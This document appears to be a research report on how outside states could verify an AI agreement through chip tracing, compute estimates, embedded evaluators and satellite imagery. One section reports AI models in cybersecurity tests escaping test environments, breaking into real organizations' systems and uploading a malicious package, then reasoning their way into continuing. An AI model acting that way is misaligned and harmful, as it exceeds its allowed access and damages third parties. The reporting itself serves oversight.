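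In the other large case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Nvidia had cataloged equipment at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to only 86,000, which left about 50,000 missing. Finding the shortfall therefore depended on a count by an insider, the chips' manufacturer. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

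In 2024, journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks. According to Allen, each network provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Smugglers have reasons to exaggerate, but few other people could have described the trade in such detail.

Investigators using only records, without an insider or prosecutor, have found much smaller quantities. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used export data to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. One trail of A100s led from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan and Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies.

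C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, did the same on a larger scale. It found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, which passed through companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS also found trade records of 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. If those chips cost about $30,000 each, as the universities' did, the shipments contained around 440. The two searches together would then have found about 500 chips, roughly a thousandth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025.

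C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mention by name. The searches still identified buyers, routes and middlemen, and other researchers can look up the same records.

Trade totals can reveal larger flows, though with less certainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for another batch of smuggled servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy nearly 80,000 chips. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, and Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. This method doesn't require an insider, but it depends on both governments continuing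 to publish their trade statistics.

All this evidence has accumulated while the United States has been trying to stop the trade. If the United States made a joint agreement with Beijing, it might bring no indictments, and a state outside the agreement would have only the trade records.

### Why totals miss what tracing finds

If chips are so hard to follow one by one, an analyst might try to find missing ones by subtraction. The *chip balance* does this for a country or for the whole world:

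Chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips located − chips in stock − chips retired

Suppose, with invented figures, that designers have sold 10 million H100-equivalents, give or take 10 percent, and that outsiders have located 4.6 million of them, give or take 20 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that none are in stock or retired. The errors are then 1 million and 0.92 million. If they are independent, they will rarely both be at their worst in the same direction, so the usual way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root:

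Gap = 10 million − 4.6 million = 5.4 million

Error = √(1² + 0.92²) million = about 1.4 million

The number of chips unaccounted for could therefore be anywhere from 4.0 to 6.8 million. If someone secretly diverted 200,000 chips, they would be included in the estimate of 5.4 million, but an analyst would have no reason to expect 5.2 million without them. Even if searchers had located nearly every chip and knew both totals to within 1 percent, the combined error would be about 140,000, so a diversion of 200,000 would barely stand out.

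Epoch AI's real estimate of 46 percent coverage is also much less certain than the invented figures in this example. The number of chips in stock is substantial too. If sales have always grown 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of all the chips ever sold were sold in the last three months. In the example, that would be 2 million chips, many of them still in warehouses or waiting for a building to get power. At the end of 2025, Nvidia itself held inventory worth $21 billion, about 30 percent of its recent quarterly sales.

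Tracing individual shipments avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the world total. If a company is barred from receiving H100s, a single customs entry can be enough to show a violation, even if everybody is uncertain about the other 10 million chips. The same subtraction can work well on a small scale. Megaspeed's missing chips were more than a third of its imports but only about half a percent of the world's computing capacity at the time, so a global balance would never have revealed them.

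An excluded state would therefore learn more from checking one importer's purchases against its data centers than from trying to account for every chip in the world. It would still need a reason to pick that importer, and it couldn't tell from tracing how much smuggling it had missed.

### Chips made in China

Researchers know less about the chips that China makes itself. Huawei, the main producer, publishes no count of its Ascend AI chips, so Epoch AI mostly combines other analysts' estimates, which vary widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascends, most of them the newer 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910C and the older 910B. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000.

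Epoch AI gives more weight to SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents for the year, with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow. Bernstein's count converts to about 390,000 H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's own performance figures for the two chips, well below the range, and the Commerce Department's would be even lower.

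Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a Chinese chip. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to see who made them, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die from TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC reportedly stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part, though Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Epoch AI says Huawei relied on TSMC dies and imported memory until the United States tightened its controls, and suggests the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

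The teardown is the best example so far of physical evidence revealing something that trade records hadn't shown. No insider or prosecutor had to identify the die, and anyone with a processor and a good laboratory could repeat the work. But tracing the order to a customer depended on TSMC, which knew whose designs it had manufactured. Opening one processor also can't show how many others contain the same part.

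Smaller Chinese companies can be easier to measure. Cambricon, which is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, reported in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025, a figure that Nvidia doesn't routinely publish. Epoch AI subtracted an estimated 7,204 small chips for other uses, leaving about 110,000 AI chips. These are equivalent to only about 29,000 H100s, so Cambricon is a minor producer, though it is the best-documented one in China.

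Information about where Chinese chips go is also scarce. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, and they left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had so little information. These gaps currently matter little for world totals. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

Chips made in China would matter a great deal under an agreement that limited the country's total number of AI chips. A chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese data center never crosses a border, so no foreign customs office records it. If the owner is a private company or the military, there may be no public tender or annual report either. An excluded state would have to start from production estimates, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 chips.

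## Can outsiders tell what a data center is training?

Outsiders usually can't tell. Analysts can calculate the largest training run a data center could carry out, and after a company releases a model, they can often estimate how much computing went into it. But unless the company says where it trained the model, little evidence connects the model to a building. Outsiders have even less evidence while a run is still under way.

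### Two ways to estimate a training run

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a developer publishes how many parameters and tokens it used, anyone can estimate the computing:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

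The original transformer, the 2017 Google design behind most current language models, is a convenient test of the formula. Google reported 213 million parameters and 300,000 training steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. With these figures, the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Epoch AI added up the arithmetic layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The formula's result is higher mainly because it counts the tables that turn words into numbers, which need almost no arithmetic.

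The other method starts from the hardware:

Training operations = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. In 2020, OpenAI wrote that it had trained its ImageGPT model for roughly 2,500 "V100-days", meaning days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI estimated the total at 8.1 × 10²¹ operations by assuming a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and 30 percent utilization.

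An analyst can apply the same formula to a building. Suppose that a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need roughly 120 MW on the illustrative figures used earlier, and that all of them work on one run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7,776,000 = about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 460 times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, from a site with less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

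The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ is Nvidia's rating for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. The draft treaty uses the H100's speed for more precise 16-bit numbers, which is half as high and would reduce the total to 2.3 × 10²⁶. Keeping the 8-bit speed but raising utilization to 50 percent would increase the total to 7.7 × 10²⁶. Outsiders also wouldn't know that the run lasted 90 days.

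### The same chips can do other work

The calculation shows the site's capacity, which may be very different from its actual use. Epoch AI notes that companies also use AI data centers for experiments and to serve users. If the operator used a quarter of the site's chips for one training run and used the rest for other work or rented them out, the run would total only about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

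Developers use even their research chips mostly for work other than training the final version of a model. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on computing to investors when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared those figures with the estimated computing behind models that each company released about three months later. An analyst who assumed that all the research spending went into the final runs would have overestimated the computing used in those runs at least twofold.

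The best-known developers use only a minority of AI chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI was using only about a tenth of them. Finding an AI data center therefore gives an analyst little reason to think that it is training a frontier model.

A visit to the site might not settle the question either. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept some log of their activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes other equipment that could help. Devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and a separate computer cluster trusted by both sides could repeat part of the declared work to check the results. Power sensors could show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing the site had done. According to the paper, a determined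 state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

### Estimates for released models

Outsiders can tell more about a model's training after its release. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,500 machine learning models, dating back to 1950. If the developer gives a figure for training compute (the number of operations in a training run), Epoch uses it. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the model's design and training data, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess about how fully the chips were used.

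When a company publishes almost nothing about a model, test scores can help outsiders estimate how much compute was used to train it. Epoch AI takes models whose training compute is known and fits a curve for each test showing how scores rise with compute. It then uses the curve to find the amount of compute that matches the score of the company's model. The method works best with many tests, and Epoch AI checks it by holding back some of the data and seeing whether the estimates remain reasonable.

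Each entry has a confidence label, which represents a 90 percent interval:

| Label | Typical evidence | Range if the estimate is 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | The developer reported everything, or everything except utilization | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the precision of the arithmetic | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | Analysts had to guess at the hardware and training time | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ |

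Epoch AI labels its estimate of the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 as Speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The top of a Speculative range is nearly 1,000 times the bottom. Such an estimate could show that a run of about 10²⁶ operations had exceeded a limit of 10²⁴, but not whether it had exceeded a limit close to 10²⁶.

There is little evidence of how accurate the guesses are. Epoch AI compares one of its estimates with a disclosed figure, but that estimate is of a model's size. It calculated that the original transformer had 210 million parameters, using the published description, and Google reported 213 million. The match confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how well analysts would do with a secret model, because Google had supplied the description.

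### Training that leaves no public trace

Epoch AI finds models by searching papers, press releases and news, and it generally adds major ones within two weeks of their release. This method can miss models that a company trains and keeps for its own use. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had an internal research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, one of its production models. It disclosed this because the internal model had broken into another organization's systems during a test. If the test had gone as planned, outsiders might never have learned of the model.

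Outside estimates of training compute can also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a model with 100 billion active parameters generated 100 trillion tokens of attempts (both figures are invented), that would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, not counting those used to adjust the parameters. An analyst who counted only the tokens in the original training text would miss all of these operations.

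A developer could also divide a training run among several sites. Four data centers with 25,000 H100-equivalents each could together perform the 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example. An analyst who looked at them one at a time would conclude that none could exceed 1.2 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. To find the correct total, the analyst would have to know that the four were working together. Shared ownership doesn't establish this, and Epoch AI says that even the buildings within one of its listed sites may not be networked. Undeclared sites would make the total even harder to estimate.

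Better training methods weaken the link between computing and ability. Suppose developers halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year (again an invented rate). After three years, a developer could use 10²⁴ operations, which is within the draft treaty's ceiling, to match a model that had once taken 8 × 10²⁴. Monitors could measure every run perfectly and still not notice that the ceiling now allowed much more capable models.

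Efficiency gains also distort estimates based on test scores. If a company needs half as much computing as its competitors to reach the same score, an estimate from the curve will be double the true amount. When Epoch AI estimated the computing used to train leading models from 2024, it tried to limit this error by comparing them only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But analysts can't easily choose the right comparison for a company that has made a secret advance.

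### Scorecards that depend on the companies

Outsiders depend heavily on what companies disclose, so researchers have begun to grade those disclosures. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Training compute was one of the topics companies were most secretive about.

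The index gives a company credit for disclosing a number even if nobody outside the company has checked it. A high score therefore means that analysts have more figures to work with, but those figures may be wrong.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies' safety practices as well as their disclosure. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies based on public documents and the companies' survey answers, and none got better than a C+. The experts could compare the companies' written promises and mark down vague ones, but they couldn't watch staff carry out safety tests. A company that secretly broke a well-written promise might therefore keep its grade.

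### Break-ins that the developer reported

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the events that an outside monitor would have had the least chance of discovering. On July 21, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations.

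In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

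That package was public, and PyPI's security software removed it automatically. But a malicious package doesn't show that an AI model uploaded it, let alone which company was testing the model. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, Anthropic staff found more tests that had been connected to the internet. One of them included a break-in from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no other cases as serious. Outsiders can't repeat that search because they don't have the transcripts.

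Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had believed the targets were simulated. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic's researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Readers of the July account could not have discovered this themselves, though Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript.

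On August 4 the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own testing (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The example is encouraging because countries like Britain might be left out of an agreement between the United States and China. But the institute was testing a version without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and it presumably needed Anthropic's cooperation to get that version.

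How much these cases matter depends on what an agreement requires. Each run involved a single copy of a model working for about 10 to 34 hours, too little to show up in satellite images, power data or trade records. An excluded state could ignore such events if the agreement limited only the size of data centers. If the agreement required developers to test their models safely or report accidents, the state would depend on the developers' honesty or on an insider.

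### Evaluators with an employee's access

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one.

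METR's first big study under the new approach shows how much more insiders can learn. Between August 12 and October 29, its staff conducted about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on training compute, test scores, staff numbers and the company's use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. An outside analyst counting chips could not have separated that contribution from the effect of a larger data center.

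Even with access, METR remained uncertain, saying it would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than others.

Readers also can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

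An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was done on weaker terms. It drew only on an internal version of the company's report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but the company made no redactions. The two cases suggest that evaluators who see more secrets may have to leave out more of their evidence, which is a problem for a foreign government that can read only the published version.

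METR has publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, however, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees. It says it took no payment for the November study, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The objection about authority is harder to answer, since Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily.

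OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

An excluded state can read what these evaluators publish, but it doesn't choose them, direct their questions or see their evidence. It also can't get a second opinion, as it could by giving a satellite image to another analyst. Anthropic mentions computing and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, but an outsider would need that information to check a limit on training runs. The company aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments outside an agreement would have reason to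 ask whether they could provide that support, and whether the evaluators could then answer their questions too.

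## Who can cut off the images and records that outside observers need?

The power to cut off these images and records lies mostly with the governments that outsiders would want to watch. The United States can restrict many of the sharpest satellite images on the market. *Shutter control* is a government's power, by law or by request, to stop satellite operators from taking or releasing images. During the 2026 war with Iran, a request from the US government was enough to stop one of the main suppliers. China can close its databases to foreigners, and data center developers can get local officials to keep a project secret.

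### How images of the Iran war disappeared

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. In the first days of the war, journalists used commercial images, many of them from Planet, to report things that governments had not. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that CNN showed a smoking operations center in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. Other news organizations concluded from images and videos that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people. President Trump denied it. A US military investigation later reached the same conclusion as the journalists, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

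On March 6 Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. Customers normally get them almost immediately. The delay did not apply to Iran, and Planet did not say whether the US government had asked for it, according to Al-Monitor's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). Four days later Planet extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet said it had consulted experts "inside and outside of government" and wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians, according to Space War's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026).

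On April 4 Planet replaced the delay with an indefinite hold that also covered images taken since March 9. This time it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region, as Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Planet described its compliance as voluntary and expected the hold to last until the war ended. Until then, it would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. The Pentagon declined to say whether it had made such a request, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026).

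Vantor, Planet's larger American competitor, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, and said that it "independently determines" its restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with Planet's claim that the government had asked every provider. Vantor has long refused to release images of American or allied bases. In wartime it may also limit who can order new pictures, or buy old ones, of areas where American or allied forces are operating or that an adversary is attacking. Perhaps officials saw no need to ask a company that already restricted much of what they wanted restricted. Journalists lost access to most of Vantor's pictures of the region too.

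Planet had begun to restore access by early July, according to the trade publication SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In November, the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in The New York Times that researchers had faced restrictions for much of the year and that Planet had reopened only part of its Middle East coverage. Their article, summarized in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), adds that the limits extended well beyond American bases, to Gaza and southern Lebanon. On December 2, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), citing the same newspaper, still described the companies as restricting access.

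Journalists covering a missile strike need pictures within days. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours matter most, because the facts are still in dispute. A 14-day delay would hardly matter to an analyst watching a data center that takes 15 to 20 months to build. The indefinite hold could have mattered a great deal, because it withheld images for nearly four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data center so far took to build. It also covered the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna was building its 100 MW site at Ajman. Analysts could still get the free Sentinel-2 images they had used to check Khazna's claims, but those are far too coarse for counting cooling fans.

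### Did the restrictions protect troops?

The stated reason for the restrictions was a fear among officials and members of Congress that Iran was using commercial images to aim at American forces. This was plausible, because a recent picture of parked aircraft would help an attacker. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company. Several news organizations reported that Iran received targeting data from Russia and images from China. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images to Iran.

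Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the restrictions worked. He said that when American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. An adversary could therefore still get such images, while journalists and aid organizations lost a source.

Chinese companies had the means to do this. China has more than 640 remote-sensing satellites in orbit, and the best commercial ones take pictures as sharp as Vantor's, according to The Economist's *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran’s war effort* (2026). According to resellers' logs, China Siwei, a state-owned supplier, photographed American and allied military sites. MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, published labeled pictures of American planes and missile batteries, though a US congressional committee thinks the pictures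 probably came from the European company Airbus.

O'Connell's argument is weaker against a short delay. Aircraft and ships move, so images of them lose much of their value to an adversary within a few days, and Chinese suppliers may not have covered every target as often as Planet did. A delay does less to protect buildings and large radars, many of which Iran could have found in old images. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem but that he was unsure an indefinite hold would add anything. He guessed that officials were embarrassed by what the images had revealed. Nobody has published evidence of that motive, but protecting troops doesn't easily explain why the restrictions covered Gaza.

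For many people who had relied on American images, Chinese ones were also a poor substitute. Some Western researchers told The Economist that they distrust suppliers with possible ties to China's armed forces, and others said Chinese companies ignored them. Governments may hesitate too. The National (2026) describes a leaked State Department memo that reportedly warned American allies against relying on Chinese satellite services because doing so could expose sensitive information to Beijing.

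Chinese companies have political limits too, which is a bigger difficulty for an excluded state. Mike Dahm, a former US naval intelligence officer, told The Economist that they do nothing the Communist Party doesn't want them to do. Beijing presumably didn't object to pictures of damaged American bases. If the United States and China ran an AI agreement together, each might prefer that nobody publish pictures of the other's suspicious data centers, and O'Connell's competitors might not supply them.

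### Counting the damage with Iranian pictures

The Washington Post still documented the damage to American bases. In an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it reported that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at US military sites in the Middle East. That was far more than the government had acknowledged.

The reporters started with 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media and identified the location shown in each. Because the images came from the side that had carried out the attacks, the reporters checked them against free Sentinel-2 images, which are much less detailed but come from a European public program with no stake in exaggerating Iran's success. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that they confirmed 109 this way. They excluded the other 19 because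 the comparison was inconclusive, and found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the images, according to The New Arab's *Iran destroyed much more at US military sites than previously acknowledged*.

The team also overlaid the Iranian pictures on the latest sharp images it had from Planet. In a separate search of older Planet images, it found ten damaged or destroyed structures missing from the Iranian releases. The final count was 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites.

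This method is biased because Iran had an incentive to publish images of its successes but not its misses. The Iranian images therefore can't reliably show how accurate the strikes were, but the bias matters less for a minimum count of damage, which is what the Post reported. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have made the analysis more precise and removed the remaining doubt about the Iranian images.

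Outsiders could use the same approach on data centers. A sharp picture from an interested government could show cooling equipment, and a free picture from a neutral source could confirm that the building exists and when its roof went on, but not the number of fans. The approach also needs a government that wants to expose the site, as Iran wanted to expose the damage, and that government would choose which sites to reveal.

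### Europe delays its free images

Sentinel images come from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation program, which normally posts them online within hours. On May 26 the United States asked the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, to delay images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The EU's governments agreed on July 13. The Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) justifies the delay by saying that other states or armed groups might use the images in ways that threatened the interests of the EU or its allies. The coordinates in its annex enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometers of sea.

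The trade publication SpaceNews first reported the delay. InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026) says that a European Commission spokesperson then confirmed it to Euractiv and said that the foreign ministers of all 27 member states had approved it. Two weeks after the EU published the decision, a one-sentence correction, the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), declared the decision's *publication* null and void, which is not the same as canceling the delay.

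The delay in fact continued, as Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found for the investigative group Bellingcat by examining when images became available. Williams also found three other regions with a 24-hour delay, none of which the EU had announced:

| Region | Delay began | Images affected |
|---|---|---|
| Red Sea | 2025 | Sentinel-2 (optical) |
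| Gulf of Aden and western Arabian Sea | 2025 | Sentinel-2 |
| Eastern Mediterranean, Gaza, and parts of Israel and the West Bank | March 28, 2026 | Sentinel-2 and Sentinel-1 (radar) |
| Gulf of Oman | July 15, 2026 | Sentinel-2 and Sentinel-1 |

The practical effect was a short delay. A Sentinel-2 satellite photographed the West Bank city of Hebron on October 26, soon after Israeli forces had demolished homes there, but analysts could not get the image of the western half until the next day.

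A week after Bellingcat published its findings, an EU spokesperson acknowledged "restrictive measures" but would not confirm where they applied. Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that the procedures stay secret unless the member states decide otherwise.

A one-day delay wouldn't matter to someone tracking the construction of a data center. The secrecy is more worrying, because an analyst who finds no recent picture of a site would want to know whether cloud cover or a government caused the gap. Still, the EU took seven weeks to approve a one-day delay, while Planet went from normal service to an indefinite hold in four weeks. The EU's spokesperson told Bellingcat that such decisions require unanimity. An EU country left out of an AI agreement could therefore presumably veto a request to hide the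 EU's images of data centers, but it couldn't veto a similar decision by Planet.

### What the law allows

American law lets the government require what it asked Planet to do voluntarily. Since 1992, every commercial satellite operator based in the United States has needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The license lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons. Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, constitutional protections for the press largely don't apply.

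The government has never formally used this power, according to CJR. It came close in October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, when the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution, so nobody else could order new pictures from it. That would be much harder today, because the government would have to buy up the time on hundreds of satellites run by several companies.

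Regulators narrowed the rules in 2020, acknowledging in them that foreign satellites can produce much of the same data. Any restriction must now apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary." An order as broad as Planet's hold, which covered several countries and had no fixed end date, probably could not have met that standard. A voluntary request doesn't have to meet it, which may be one reason officials preferred a request to an order.

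The same distinction would matter under an AI agreement. Washington could argue that detailed pictures of data centers help saboteurs or reveal military capabilities. But the agreement might last for decades, so a formal order covering every large data center would be hard to justify under a rule that limits such orders to the shortest possible period. An informal request could last as long as the companies were willing to comply.

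Congress can also restrict images of a particular country permanently, as it has done for Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, part of the defense authorization act for 1997, bars American companies from selling images of Israel and the Palestinian territories that are sharper than those available from non-American sellers, according to Al-Shabaka's *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception*. In practice the limit was two meters per pixel for about two decades, until the US government relaxed it to 40 centimeters in 2020. Even the relaxed limit is too coarse to count the fans on an Israeli data center. A similar law for American data centers would leave outsiders dependent on foreign satellites.

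### The largest customer

The US government rarely needs to threaten a satellite company's license, because it is also the industry's largest customer. Ballinger thinks this gives the government's requests considerable weight. Planet told CJR that defense and intelligence was the fastest-growing part of its business, expanding by more than 50 percent in 2025. Media organizations and researchers are much less valuable customers, so a company that had to choose between them and the Pentagon would readily choose the Pentagon, even if nobody mentioned a contract.

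The House Intelligence Committee wants to make the government's influence more systematic. It has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate commercial satellite companies, particularly those that regularly supply the government. According to NEWSru.co.il, supporters expect this to give officials tighter control over the images that companies sell worldwide. A clause in an American procurement contract could then limit what a foreign government can buy.

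Non-American companies are less exposed to this pressure. During the hold on Planet's images, journalists bought pictures from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each and used resellers in Germany, Australia and South Korea. But Airbus would not tell CJR its policy for the region, saying only that it complied with sanctions and export controls.

Free images are not guaranteed either. The Trump administration has cut funding for the next satellite in NASA's Landsat program, which has supplied public images for decades, and told NASA to study whether private companies could take over. Researchers warn that a private takeover could expose Landsat to the same pressures that Planet faces.

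### Ukraine loses its access

A government that relies on images paid for by somebody else can lose access to them. The United States had been giving Ukraine access to unclassified commercial images that the US government had bought. It temporarily suspended that access in March 2025, when President Trump paused military aid and intelligence sharing.

Ukraine lost the images because of a political dispute with the United States, its supplier and wartime partner; nobody claimed that Russia was misusing them. A state outside an AI agreement, asking for images that might embarrass the members, would be in a weaker position than Ukraine. Buying directly from a company would help somewhat, since the United States could not end the service simply by closing a government account, but Planet's paying customers lost their images too.

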